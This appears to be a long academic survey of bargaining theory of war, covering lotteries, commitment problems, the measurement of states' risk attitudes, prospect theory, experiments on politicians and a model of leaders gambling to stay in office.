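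Powell argues that even when the stake is indivisible, there can be agreements that both states prefer to war, but the states may be unable to commit to them. He builds on a brief suggestion in Fearon's 1995 article that when no compromise exists, states could choose at random between two outcomes or alternate between them.

A stake can be hard to split either because it is indivisible or because a state has convex utility over it and so places little value on half. In both cases, a lottery creates an option between getting the whole stake and getting none of it. Money can sometimes do the same, since whichever state gets a disputed island could compensate the other.

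Whether compensation satisfies a risk-acceptant state depends on what its utility is convex in. Suppose two states have convex utility for territory but value money in proportion to the amount. One could take the whole stake and pay the other a yearly sum worth half as much. Each would then have a utility of 0.5, compared with 0.4 from war in the example above, and neither would need to gamble. But if the convex curve applies to the total value of everything a state receives, money worth half the stake is no more attractive than half the stake itself.

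### Why the loser would fight anyway

Before the coin toss, both states prefer it to war. If A wins, B is entitled to nothing, but its army is as strong as before and it still values a war at 0.4. B will therefore do better by attacking than by accepting the result.

If the bargaining range is empty, even a lottery that leaves the loser with something can't replace the war. Once the lottery has been held, the states face a known division of the stake, with x going to state A and 1 − x to state B. A accepts it only if x is at least its reservation share r<sub>A</sub>, and B accepts it only if 1 − x is at least r<sub>B</sub>. An empty range means that r<sub>A</sub> + r<sub>B</sub> is greater than 1, so no value of x meets both conditions, and whatever the result, at least one state prefers war to it.

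This derivation covers any draw that divides the stake once and for all, regardless of how many results it can have or how likely each one is. It assumes only that the odds and costs of war stay the same after the draw. With the numbers above, A fights if it receives less than 0.63 of the stake, and B fights if A receives more than 0.37. Every possible result therefore gives at least one state a reason to fight, and a result between 0.37 and 0.63 gives both a reason.

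A lottery can be self-enforcing if a bargaining range exists and every possible result lies inside it. In Mesterton-Gibbons's case with an exponent of 1.5, A prefers war to any division that gives it less than 0.34, and B prefers war to any division that gives A more than 0.46. They could toss a coin to decide whether A gets 0.35 or 0.45, and neither would have a reason to fight afterwards. But they could also have agreed to give A 0.40 without a coin toss. Without outside enforcement, a lottery with a final result therefore keeps the peace only between states that could have agreed on a fixed division instead.

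States that foresee this gain nothing from holding the lottery. If the loser always attacks, war follows however the coin lands, and each state can expect 0.4 from it, the same as if they had fought at the start.

A similar difficulty can arise between risk-neutral states when wars take time. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) model a war that lasts for a fixed period, during which each state holds part of the disputed territory. Their opening example is the Tamil Tigers, who governed territory for more than two decades during the Sri Lankan civil war, which they eventually lost. In the model, a weak and impatient state may fight to keep what it holds for now, while a strong and patient one fights for what it will probably win later. Their combined demands can then exceed the whole stake.

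Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of winning but would hold only a tenth of the territory during the war, and each state loses the equivalent of another tenth in each year of fighting. A is patient and puts 90 per cent of the weight on the years after the war, while B puts only 30 per cent there. War is then worth 0.72 of the territory to A and 0.62 to B, a total of 1.34.

A peaceful deal that copied the war would leave B with nine tenths of the territory for as long as the fighting would have lasted, then transfer enough land to bring A's share to 0.8. The deal is worth 0.73 to A and 0.69 to B, so both prefer it to war. But when the transfer is due, B will refuse to hand over the land, because it prefers a war worth 0.62 to keeping 0.2 of the territory for good. A can foresee this and rejects the deal at the start. Spaniel and colleagues compare the deal to a weighted coin toss for an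 indivisible stake, which would also avoid the costs of war but lacks credibility too.

### What would make the result stick

Powell compares the costless lottery to binding arbitration. Two firms with a contract dispute can save the cost of a lawsuit by going to an arbitrator, and both will want to if their chances of winning are about the same as in court. But arbitration is of little use if the losing firm can ignore the award or sue anyway. States that hold a lottery have the same problem unless an outside power will enforce the result.

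The enforcement would have to be strong. A state that has lost everything in the lottery keeps the peace only if war is worth no more than zero to it, so its cost of fighting must be at least as large as its chance of winning. In the example, an outside power would have to threaten a punishment that raised the loser's cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.5. Or each state could deposit something worth 0.4 in utility with a third party and forfeit it if it lost the lottery and attacked.

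At even odds, the extra punishment has to be at least 0.5 − c, so the lottery needs more enforcement when the cost of war, c, is low. A low c also means that even a slight taste for risk is enough to eliminate the bargaining range. Outside enforcement therefore has to be strongest in the disputes where states are most likely to need a lottery.

Winning the draw might also make a state so much stronger that the loser couldn't challenge the result. Powell discusses disputes over territory that affects future military strength, such as the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967. If the winner's possession of the stake left the loser with only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, a war would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the loser, so it would gain nothing by attacking.

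A lottery is difficult to carry out because the loser has to hand over the stake. Until it does, it still has an even chance of winning a war, so it would rather fight immediately, for an expected utility of 0.4, than give up both the stake and its ability to fight for it. Powell finds the same mechanism in several kinds of war. When power is about to shift far enough and fast enough, the state losing power does better by fighting while it is still strong.

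Before the draw, both states would have to leave their weapons with a third party that they trusted to return them only to the winner. Disarming equally would not be enough, because their odds in a war would still be even, and a war between two poorly armed states might be less destructive, which would make the loser of the draw more willing to fight.

A decisive war disarms the loser, so its result doesn't need a guarantor. In Powell's model, the winner takes all the territory and eliminates the other state, so nobody is left to dispute the result. A coin toss would be less destructive, but a risk-acceptant state that chooses war hasn't necessarily overlooked that option, because it may not be available to states that can't bind themselves to the result. For this reason, Powell classes risk acceptance with commitment problems.

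Only wars that leave the loser unable to fight on have this advantage. After an armistice, both sides may still have armies. If their odds and costs in another war are the same as before, the derivation applies to the new border as it does to the result of a lottery.

### Drawing lots again and again

Some groups seem to have used lotteries without a court to enforce them. Fearon, citing Diego Gambetta's book on the Sicilian Mafia, reports that Mafia dons apparently avoided costly wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. This probably worked because there was always another contract. A family that lost one draw could expect to win a later one, but only if it left the winner alone.

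The same logic can work for risk-acceptant states if the stake is awarded repeatedly for limited periods instead of once and for all. Suppose the two states in the example draw lots every year for possession of the whole stake during that year, and each adds up its utility over the years. A state that loses this year's draw gets nothing this year but has an expected utility of 0.5 in every later year. If it values each year's benefits at a fraction δ of the previous year's, continuing the draws is worth a yearly average of 0.5δ. War is worth 0.4 a year, so the loser will wait for the next draw if δ is at least 0.8.

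The states could also take turns holding the stake, which would remove the randomness. A state that goes without the stake this year would average δ/(1 + δ) from then on, which is at least 0.4 if δ is two thirds or more. Alternating is easier to sustain than drawing lots because the state without the stake knows it will have it next year.

Fearon discusses alternation using the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. In principle, the two rival candidates could have taken turns ruling, with three years for one and one for the other if necessary. Fearon doubts that anyone thought of proposing this, and he argues that it would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically.

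Repetition also fails if holding the stake for a year makes a state much stronger, since that state may then refuse to give it up. And repetition helps only a state that values having the whole stake for a limited time. A government that wants a valley for an irrigation network may get little from controlling it every other year.

### Several prizes instead of one

States with more than one dispute may be able to give each prize whole to one side. Suppose two states both claim two equally valuable islands, and each has a convex utility curve for each island. Half of each island gives a state only 0.25 of the total possible utility, but one whole island gives it 0.5. If war over both islands is worth 0.4 to each state, they can take one island each without a lottery, and both do better than by fighting. Neither then has a reason to attack if an attack on one island would put both at risk.

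This exchange stops working if the states have convex utility for their total territory. One island is then simply half the stake and is worth 0.25. Nor can they solve the problem by holding a separate contest for each island. With two fair and independent contests, each state has a one-in-four chance of winning both islands and an even chance of winning exactly one. The expected utility is

0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375,

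which is already below the value of war. If the states divide the stake into n equal prizes and hold a fair contest for each, the expected utility falls to 0.25 + 0.25/n. As n grows, the wins and losses tend to cancel out, and each state ends up close to the even split it was unwilling to accept.

Small contests are easier to accept because no single loss is a disaster, but they are a poor substitute for war if a state wants a chance to win everything. Whether they could replace a war depends on whether the state wants complete control of particular places or an overwhelming share of the total.

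### Disagreement about the odds, and a liking for fighting

Powell's lottery copies the odds of war, so the two states have to agree on those odds. He assumes complete information, which implies that they do. Suppose instead that each state thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and that fighting reduces each one's payoff by 0.1. Both then value war at 0.7, so each wants at least a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery, and no lottery can give both of them that.

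Even if the states disagree about their chances of winning, there is a lottery that both prefer to war as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 1 + c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, or 1.2 in this case. If each put its chance of winning at 55 per cent, for example, both would still prefer a fair coin toss to war.

Political scientists disagree about whether mutual optimism can explain wars between rational states. Geoffrey Blainey thought a crisis was more dangerous when the two sides disagreed about their relative strength. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay called this explanation theoretically incoherent in 2007. Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that existing models do show how such beliefs lead to fighting. An optimistic state may hold out for better terms at a greater risk of war, or take costly actions to demonstrate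 its strength. Replacing the war with a lottery wouldn't remove this problem, because the states would have to bargain over its odds instead of over shares of the stake.

Powell's argument also assumes that states lose utility by fighting. A state that enjoys fighting may not want to avoid it. Suppose A's enjoyment exceeds its losses by 0.05 in utility, while B loses 0.1 by fighting. If each is equally likely to win, A values war at 0.55 and would turn down a fair coin toss. But B would accept any lottery that gives A less than a 60 per cent chance, so a lottery that gives A a 57 per cent chance is better than war for both. Such a lottery exists unless A's net enjoyment of the war is at least as large as B's loss.

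A state may reject an even split and go to war because it likes fighting or because it likes risk. In principle, one could find out which by offering it a lottery with the same odds as the war and a reliable guarantee that both sides would honour the result. A state that only likes risk would accept, while one that enjoys the fighting more than it minds the losses would still choose war.

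## How to tell whether a state is risk-acceptant

An analyst can't test two hostile governments' attitudes to risk by offering them a guaranteed lottery, and so has to infer each state's attitude from its past choices, from its leaders, or from how people in general treat gains and losses. The inference also needs a unit of measurement, because a risk-acceptant state prefers a gamble to the gamble's average outcome, and we can only average outcomes that are measured in units.

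### Which units to average in

The game theorist Barry O'Neill (1998) argues in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that most international stakes have no suitable units. To call a utility curve convex, we have to know which steps along the horizontal axis are equal. With money this is easy, because the steps from $2 to $3 and from $5 to $6 are both one dollar. A scale that lets us compare steps this way is called an interval scale, and land, deaths and unemployment also have one.

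But a government deciding whether to join an alliance or intervene in a conflict usually cares about several things, and some of them have no units. Nobody can say, for example, whether the step from defeat to stalemate is as large as the step from stalemate to victory. O'Neill concludes that calling a government risk-averse or risk-acceptant in such a decision is meaningless, because there is no average outcome to compare the gamble with.

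A stake can also have more than one good scale. In O'Neill's example, someone invests $10,000 for ten years at an annual interest rate i, and their utility is i<sup>3/2</sup>. This curve is convex, so the investor is risk-acceptant over interest rates. With the final sum w in units of $10,000, w = (1 + i)<sup>10</sup>, and the same utility written in terms of w is

(w<sup>1/10</sup> − 1)<sup>3/2</sup>.

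This function is concave only when i is above 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent, although O'Neill describes it simply as concave. The threshold comes from the second derivative, which is negative when 0.05(1 + i) < 0.9i. Above it, the same investor is risk-averse over money. At lower rates the function is convex, and the investor is risk-acceptant on both scales.

Above 5.9 per cent, the example works as O'Neill intends. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the investment earns 8 or 12 per cent. The investor finds the toss as good as a certain 10.1 per cent, which would produce about $26,170. The toss's average rate is only 10 per cent, so the investor is risk-acceptant when outcomes are measured in interest rates. But its average final sum is about $26,320, because compounding makes the final sum rise faster at higher rates, so the same investor is risk-averse when outcomes are measured in money.

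O'Neill argues that money isn't necessarily the right scale, because people want money in order to spend it. If the investor is saving for a holiday, and the length of the holiday isn't proportional to its price, the number of days is a third scale and may give a different answer again. A dispute over a province has the same ambiguity, since we could measure the province in square kilometres, inhabitants or tax revenue.

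### Why the bargaining range does not depend on the units

A different scale can change which states we call risk-acceptant, but not whether two states have a settlement that both prefer to war, because the possible settlements, the war, and each state's utility for every outcome stay the same.

In the earlier example, both states have the utility function x² and need 55 per cent of the land to stay at peace. If we instead describe each settlement by an index equal to the square of A's share of the land, A's utility becomes a straight line, so A becomes risk-neutral. A still won't accept less than 0.30 on the index, which is 55 per cent of the land, and B won't let A have more than 0.20, which is 45 per cent, so the range is still empty. B now looks more risk-acceptant than before. A settlement at 0.5 on the index leaves B with only 29 per cent of the land, which it values at 0.09.

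O'Neill accepts that Fearon's model is sound for territory, which has units, but asks what its conclusions about risk mean for disputes that have none. Fearon's proof contains most of an answer. The step that uses concavity says that A values a share x at x or more, and that B values the remaining 1 − x at 1 − x or more. Adding the two gives

u<sub>A</sub>(x) + u<sub>B</sub>(1 − x) ≥ 1,

which compares utilities only and no longer depends on the units of the stake. The reverse also holds. If the two utilities add up to at least 1 at every possible settlement, we can use A's own utility as the scale. A is then risk-neutral, B's curve never falls below the straight line, and the proof goes through. So Fearon's guarantee doesn't need territory or money. It needs a series of settlements without gaps, running from complete victory for one side to complete victory for the other, in which the two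 sides' utilities never add up to less than 1.

We could therefore ask, about any proposed treaty, even one about alliances or prestige, what chance of complete victory, with complete defeat as the alternative, each government would consider exactly as good as the treaty. If A's answer is 40 per cent and B's is 45 per cent, the treaty's utilities to A and B are 0.40 and 0.45, which add up to 0.85. The treaty can then be acceptable to both only if their costs of war add up to at least 0.15. A treaty that fails this test rules out only itself, but if every treaty between the two extremes fails, no settlement is acceptable to both and the bargaining range is empty.

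### Two definitions that need no units

O'Neill's proposed method for comparing two parties also relies on these break-even chances. We match each of A's outcomes with B's equivalent, such as defeat with defeat and victory with victory, and plot B's utilities against A's. If the points form a convex curve, B is more risk-acceptant than A. If the only outcomes are defeat, a treaty and victory, the government with the lower break-even chance is more risk-acceptant, which in the example is A.

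Such a comparison can show that one leader is more willing to gamble than another, but not whether there is a deal both would accept. If the break-even chances were 60 and 65 per cent instead of 40 and 45, A would still be more risk-acceptant. But the utilities would add up to 1.25, and at some odds both governments would prefer the treaty even to a costless war.

O'Neill's other definition applies to a single party that cares about several separate things. Suppose one coin toss gives a state both of two islands or neither, and another decides which one it gets. Both tosses give the state an even chance of each island, so the choice between them doesn't depend on which island it likes better. O'Neill calls the state risk-acceptant if it prefers the toss for both or neither. The states in the earlier example that cared about their total territory are risk-acceptant in this sense. They valued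 one island at 0.25 and both at 1, so the toss for both or neither was worth 0.5 to them and the toss for one island was worth 0.25.

Two states can both be risk-acceptant by this definition and still have an easy settlement if they want different things. Suppose each values its favourite island at 0.7, the other at 0.1 and the pair at 1. Each prefers a coin toss for both islands, worth 0.5, to a coin toss over which one it gets, worth 0.4. But if their favourites are different islands, each can take its own and get 0.7 for certain. Testing each state separately would not reveal this settlement.

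### What a risky choice reveals

Even a very risk-averse leader will take a gamble if the safe course is bad enough, because anyone who maximises expected utility takes the option with the higher expected utility, whatever the shape of their utility curve. A choice between a safe course and an uncertain one is therefore not enough to establish a leader's attitude to risk, although historians and political scientists often infer it this way. O'Neill gives the example of the Suez Crisis of 1956, in which scholars have called Britain and France risk-acceptant for intervening and President Eisenhower cautious for staying out.

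O'Neill illustrates the mistake with an examination question. A risk-averse person must choose between a certain outcome with a utility of 100 and a gamble with an expected utility of 100. The person is indifferent, because the utilities already include the dislike of risk, but students tend to answer that the person will take the certain outcome.

He also suspects that scholars select their cases with hindsight. They have mostly called decisions risk-acceptant when the leader later regretted them. For example, a study might cover Kennedy's invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs but not his blockade during the missile crisis. The blockade was also a gamble, but it seems like a chance worth taking because it worked.

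In the bargaining model, a state's refusal to settle shows that it is risk-acceptant only if a risk-neutral state would have accepted the offer. Suppose a government refuses half of a territory and goes to war. If it expected to win with a probability of 0.6 and to lose 0.2 in utility by fighting, war was worth 0.4 to it. A risk-neutral government would have valued half the territory at 0.5 and accepted, so this government's utility curve must fall below the risk-neutral straight line at that point. But if it put its chance of winning at 0.8, war was worth 0.6, and a risk-neutral government would also have refused.

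A confident government and a risk-acceptant one can behave in the same way. To separate them, we need to know what the government believed about its chances and costs before the war, which we can't infer from the result of the war. We also need to know whether it trusted the other side to keep the agreement, because if it didn't, it may have rejected the offer for that reason alone.

### Scores for whole states

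Some researchers have tried to measure risk attitudes for many states at once. The best-known attempt is by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. In his original theory of war, a state compares losing a war, the status quo and winning. He plots the state's utility for each outcome, spacing the three outcomes equally along the horizontal axis. If the utility of the status quo lies above the straight line from defeat to victory, the state is risk-averse.

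O'Neill objects that the equal distances are arbitrary, so the result can depend on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. Suppose a state's utility is 0.1 for losing, 0.6 for the status quo and 1 for winning. The status quo's utility is above 0.55, the midpoint between losing and winning, so the state looks risk-averse. If the analyst then divides defeat into losing badly (0), losing (0.1) and losing indecisively (0.3), and spaces all five outcomes equally, utility rises in steps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The curve is now convex and the state looks risk-acceptant, although its preferences haven't changed.

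In *The War Trap Revisited*, Bueno de Mesquita (1985) made risk attitudes central to the theory and gave states concave or convex utility functions. The revised measure uses a state's alliances as evidence of its foreign policy. It calculates the state's insecurity under each policy it could have chosen by adding up what every other state would expect to gain by attacking it. A state is risk-averse if its actual policy keeps its insecurity near the minimum, and risk-acceptant if its policy leaves it much more exposed. For example, a state whose insecurity could range from 2 to 10 and is actually 3 would count as strongly risk-averse.

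Bueno de Mesquita reports that the revised theory explains a substantial part of why some threats escalate to war and others don't. O'Neill objects that a state may be secure through luck. If the alliances it wants for trade or ideology happen to be the safest ones, it will count as risk-averse without having given up anything for its safety. The scores may still predict conflict, since a state that others would gain by attacking may well end up at war. But accurate predictions wouldn't show that the state is risk-acceptant, or what share of a disputed territory it would accept.

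According to O'Neill, a 1992 study of great-power conflict by Paul Huth, Scott Bennett and Christopher Gelpi treats a state as risk-averse if it avoids choices whose probabilities are unclear. Psychologists usually call this ambiguity aversion. A government could dislike unclear odds and still happily accept an even chance of winning everything, and O'Neill cites experiments in which attitudes toward ambiguity and risk were uncorrelated. In the bargaining model both states know the probability of victory, so ambiguity aversion has no effect on the bargaining range.

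### Losses and reference points

We could start from how people generally treat risk, which prospect theory describes, instead of measuring each state. In this theory, published by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, which may be what they have now or what they feel entitled to. They tend to be risk-averse about gains and risk-acceptant about losses, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. They also tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

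For war, this suggests a government that has lost territory will gamble to get it back. Jack Levy, a leading advocate of prospect theory in international relations, wrote that leaders take excessive risks after losses of territory, reputation or domestic support. O'Neill replies that "excessive" means more than expected value would justify, and that nobody has said how to combine territory, reputation and support into one expected value.

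Where the stake does have units, we can put prospect theory into Fearon's model, as Maresca (2025), in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, has done. In the simpler of his two models, each side feels entitled to the whole stake, so both see every compromise as a loss. If A receives x, the value to A is

−λ(1 − x)<sup>β</sup>.

A side that is risk-seeking about losses has β below 1, and a loss-averse side has λ above 1. If λ is 1 and neither side distorts probabilities, the model is an ordinary expected utility model with a convex curve, and the range closes for the reasons already given. Maresca acknowledges that plain risk-seeking would produce similar results.

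Loss aversion can also eliminate the bargaining range. Maresca subtracts the cost of fighting, c, without multiplying it by λ, so a higher λ makes the cost smaller relative to the stake. Suppose the odds are even, β is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.2. With λ = 1, the bargaining range runs from 0.45 to 0.55. With λ = 2, the cost has half the effect, and the range is empty because A demands at least 0.57 and B concedes at most 0.43.

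This result depends on applying loss aversion to lost territory but not to lost soldiers. If the cost of fighting is also a loss, we should multiply it by λ too. In this model λ then cancels out, and loss aversion has no effect on the range. Prospect theory gives no obvious reason why a government would be loss-averse about a province but not about an army.

Maresca also shows that distorted probabilities alone can empty the range, even when β and λ are both 1. Under one of the distortions he considers, each side treats an even chance of losing everything as if it were about 27 per cent. Both then act as if they were likely to win, although both know the true odds. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, A demands at least 0.63, but B concedes at most 0.37. Neither side has a convex utility curve here, so their refusal to settle does not show that they are risk-acceptant in the sense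 used so far.

Maresca's second model lets the reference points vary, which can change the results completely. The following figures are for even odds, costs of 0.1, λ = 2, undistorted probabilities and an exponent of 0.5 for both gains and losses.

| What the two sides compare a settlement with | Least that A accepts | Most that B lets A have | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feels entitled to the whole stake | 0.70 | 0.30 | none |
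| Both start from an even split | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

If both sides take an even split as their reference point, they keep the peace because the possible loss from war weighs more on each of them than the possible gain. If each feels entitled to everything, the same aversion to loss makes them fight. Maresca suggests the Israeli–Palestinian conflict as an example of the second case, since some people on each side feel entitled to all of the former British Mandate. He argues that in such a conflict, better information and more credible promises may achieve nothing unless the reference points change.

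A reference point is part of each side's preferences, unlike the choice of units. A mediator who persuaded both sides to compare a settlement with the present border instead of their largest claim would change what they are willing to accept.

The bargaining range is less likely to be empty when only one side expects a loss. In her dissertation *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining* (2021), Tatevik Movsisyan argues that a state that expects to lose from a crisis becomes risk-acceptant and gives more weight to the future, while a state that expects to gain does not. This would make threatened states harder to coerce than their military strength suggests. A range can still exist if the state that expects to gain is risk-averse, as in the earlier example with exponents of 2 and 0.5.

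Most people may not be loss-averse. Wang and Camerer (2024) measured attitudes to losses in three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 people in total and real payments. About half were willing to accept gambles that included a possible loss and had a negative expected value. Earlier studies, most of which used students or laboratory volunteers, had found that 70 to 90 per cent of people were loss-averse. Wang and Camerer also found that loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, so their result may not apply to heads of government.

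### Experiments on politicians

Several researchers have tested politicians, since ordinary people don't start wars. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel a version of the "Asian disease" problem made famous by Kahneman and Tversky. In the standard version, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants get the same choice described in terms of deaths, so they are told that 400 people die under the first programme.

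This is a proper test of risk attitudes by O'Neill's standard, because lives are countable and both programmes save 200 people on average. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives the following estimates for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Share choosing the risky programme | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
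| Described as lives saved | 41% (32–52) | 36% (33–39) |
| Described as deaths | 80% (69–88) | 71% (67–74) |
| Overall | 63% (53–71) | 54% (51–57) |

Politicians chose the risky programme more often than citizens in both versions, but the sample of politicians was small. A rough calculation from the intervals gives an overall gap of 9 percentage points with a margin of error of about the same size, so the true difference could be zero. The wording had a much larger effect, shifting politicians' choices by 39 points and citizens' by 35. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave 440 local politicians in the United States a similar problem, and the wording changed their stated preferences too.

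No single utility curve over lives can explain these answers, because the outcomes are identical in the two versions. Many of these politicians would count as risk-averse in one version and risk-acceptant in the other. If governments behave the same way, one risk exponent cannot describe a government in every crisis.

Researchers disagree about how politicians compare with everyone else. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected utility theory in the way prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. In the experiment reported in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians were less risk-averse than students about gains and less risk-loving about losses, so they were closer to risk neutrality in both cases. Vis and Stolwijk (2022), in *In a league of their own*,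 compared Dutch local politicians with students and found little evidence of a difference in judgement and decision-making.

Some of the disagreement may come from the comparison groups. Wang and Camerer's results suggest that students are more loss-averse than the general population, so the same politicians could look bold compared with students but cautious compared with citizens. Any relative measure has this weakness, because its result depends on which group the researchers chose.

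Surveys that ask people directly about their attitudes give a clearer result. *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of Bundestag members from late 2011. The members rated themselves as far more willing to take risks than the general population did, and more willing than even the self-employed did. But politicians may have reasons to appear bold, and someone can be more willing to take risks than the average German and still be risk-averse, preferring half of a prize for certain to an even chance of winning all of it.

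### From a leader's gambles to a state's stake in war

These experiments mostly show whether a person seeks or avoids risk, not how strongly. Someone with the utility function x<sup>1.05</sup> would choose the risky programme in the disease problem, because it saves as many people on average as the safe one. But two states with that utility function and even odds have an empty bargaining range only if war costs each of them less than about 2 per cent of the value of the stake. For the range to be empty when war costs each side 20 per cent, both would have to prefer a 30 per cent chance of everything to a certain half, and the disease problem doesn't test for a preference that strong.

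An experiment could measure the strength of a person's risk preference by changing the odds of a gamble until the person switches between it and a safe option. O'Neill describes psychologists who did this with everyday dilemmas. For example, they asked students how likely a woman would have to be to succeed as a musician before she should give up a secure career in medicine. The answer is a break-even chance, like the one we would want from a government considering a treaty.

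Attitudes to risk also vary with the kind of danger. O'Neill cites reviews that found people fairly consistent within each of three kinds of risk (financial, physical and emotional) but not across them. A leader who speculates on the stock market may therefore be careful with an army. Within one kind of decision, a ranking of leaders by risk acceptance probably does carry over from case to case. If one leader is more risk-acceptant than another about the same set of outcomes, the first would choose to fight whenever the second would. A change of leader could then make war more likely without any change in the balance of power, but to tell which leader is more risk-acceptant, we would need to have seen both make similar decisions.

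Leaders may not be thinking about the disputed territory when they decide what counts as a loss. Linde and Vis found that votes influenced politicians' reference points more than policy did. A leader who has lost a province but is ahead in the polls might therefore be cautious, while one who has lost no territory might gamble because an election is going badly. The threat of removal from office can also push a leader with no taste for risk to gamble.

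A personality test would also miss cases like the irrigated valley, where the stake itself makes the state's utility curve convex. There it would be better to ask the engineers what half the valley would produce than to ask the leader about hypothetical epidemics.

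## How the fear of losing office can make a leader gamble

A leader who expects a dispute to end badly may also expect supporters to remove them from office. The leader would then lose little more from an even worse outcome, but might stay in office if the outcome were better. Goemans and Fey build a model of war on this incentive to gamble. In their model, the convex part of the leader's utility curve comes from domestic politics, so the leader need not enjoy risk and the stake need not lose value when divided.

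### How supporters bend the curve

The leaders of two countries, A and B, dispute a territorial stake of size 1, and x is again A's share. Both leaders care only about staying in power, which has a utility of 1, while removal has a utility of 0. Each country has a selectorate of n people, and its leader stays in power if at least half of them are supportive.

Each member of A's selectorate supports the leader with probability x, which is A's share of the stake. Each member of B's selectorate supports B's leader with probability α(1 − x), where a higher α means a smaller share satisfies B's supporters. A's leader has an even chance of staying in office when A gets half the stake. B's leader has an even chance when B gets 1/(2α) of it, which is 67 per cent if α is 0.75 and 40 per cent if α is 1.25.

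If the members make up their minds independently, Goemans and Fey approximate a leader's chance of staying in office as

u(x) = Φ(√n × (s(x) − ½)),

where s(x) is the probability that any one member is supportive and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With 200 members, raising A's share from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the leader's chance from almost nothing to 8 per cent. The next tenth of the stake raises it to 50 per cent, the one after that to 92 per cent, and a further tenth to nearly 100 per cent.

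The curve is therefore convex where a leader expects removal and concave where their office is safe. Prospect theory has a curve of similar shape but attributes it to psychology. Here, the leader is neutral about risks to office and likes or dislikes risk over territory only because of how territory affects their support.

By the same formula, a leader with 45 per cent support has a 41 per cent chance of surviving if the selectorate has 20 members and a 1 per cent chance if it has 2,000. Goemans and Fey suggest that leaders with larger selectorates may therefore have more extreme attitudes to risk. This assumes that supporters decide independently. Real supporters hear the same news and tend to change their minds together, which would make the curve for a large selectorate less steep.

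### Choosing how much to risk

In Fearon's model, the winner of a war takes everything, and each side's odds of winning are fixed. Goemans and Fey instead fix only the average outcome, x<sub>0</sub>, which both leaders know. Before a war, x<sub>0</sub> is the status quo, and during one it is the result both sides expect from the fighting. In their model, war means choosing a gamble over a certain settlement, and a leader can choose any gamble whose average is x<sub>0</sub>. For example, a general can move soldiers from one part of the front to attack on another, which makes both a breakthrough and a collapse more likely.

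Suppose x<sub>0</sub> is 0.8, α is 0.75 and each selectorate has 200 members. B can expect a fifth of the stake, but its leader needs about two thirds, so removal is almost certain. A win-or-lose war with the same average would give B a 20 per cent chance of the whole stake and its leader about the same chance of survival. The leader can survive with less than the whole stake, so the best gamble offers a 24 per cent chance of 82 per cent of it and otherwise nothing. This raises the leader's chance of survival to 23 per cent.

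We can find this gamble on a graph by drawing a straight line that starts at the point of total defeat and just touches the utility curve from above. The gamble's two outcomes are the two points where the line meets the curve.

Being able to choose the spread matters more when supporters are easier to satisfy. With α at 1.25, B's leader can aim for just under half the stake and stay in office 39 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as in a win-or-lose war.

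Fearon doubted that many leaders like risk enough to cause a war. Goemans and Fey reply that he had in mind leaders who like risk over the whole range of outcomes, and that leaders who like it only when their prospects are bad don't seem to be rare. Their model assumes that fighting has no cost, but they point out that the leader who gambles strictly prefers gambling, so the result still holds if war has some cost, as long as it isn't too high.

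### Why a secure leader may let the other gamble

A's leader moves first and either offers a settlement or gambles. If B's leader receives an offer, they can accept it or reject it and gamble. If A's leader has gambled, B's leader can increase the spread of the outcomes but not reduce it. Neither leader has any private information. Theorem 1 describes what happens when the selectorates are large:

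- If B's leader is safe at x<sub>0</sub>, A's leader chooses whatever gamble suits them best. This means war if A's leader expects removal, and no gamble if A's leader is safe too.
- If B's leader expects removal and α is below 1, B's leader gambles.
- If B's leader expects removal and α is above 1, A's leader offers just enough to prevent the gamble, and B's leader accepts.

A secure leader dislikes risk and would like to prevent the gamble, but doing so may mean giving up their own office. The following figures, again for x<sub>0</sub> = 0.8 and 200 members, show how this sacrifice depends on α.

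| | α = 0.75 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the stake that would buy off B's leader | 60% | 38% |
| Chance that A's leader stays in office after paying it | 8% | 95% |
| Chance that A's leader stays in office if B's leader gambles | 76% | 82% |

When α is 0.75, A's leader would have to give up so much that A's supporters would probably revolt. The leader is safer refusing and hoping that the gamble fails, which it does about three times in four. When α is 1.25, A can make the concession and still keep more than half of the stake.

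The dividing line at α = 1 comes from adding up the shares of the stake that the two leaders need, much like adding up reservation shares. A's leader needs half, so both can be safe only if B's leader needs less than half. Goemans and Fey interpret α as the relative importance of the war to the two selectorates and say that only this ratio affects the result. But the result also depends on how much each leader needs, which they fix at half for A. If both leaders needed 62.5 per cent of the stake, their supporters would be equally demanding, yet no division would keep both in office. With the same x<sub>0</sub> and 200 members, A's leader would then have a 2 per cent chance of surviving a settlement and a 74 per cent chance of surviving B's gamble.

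The proof also assumes that A's leader is secure whenever B's is not. This fails when α is 0.75 and A's expected share is between a third and a half, because both leaders then expect removal. No settlement can keep both in office in that range either, so this gap in the proof doesn't make peace more likely.

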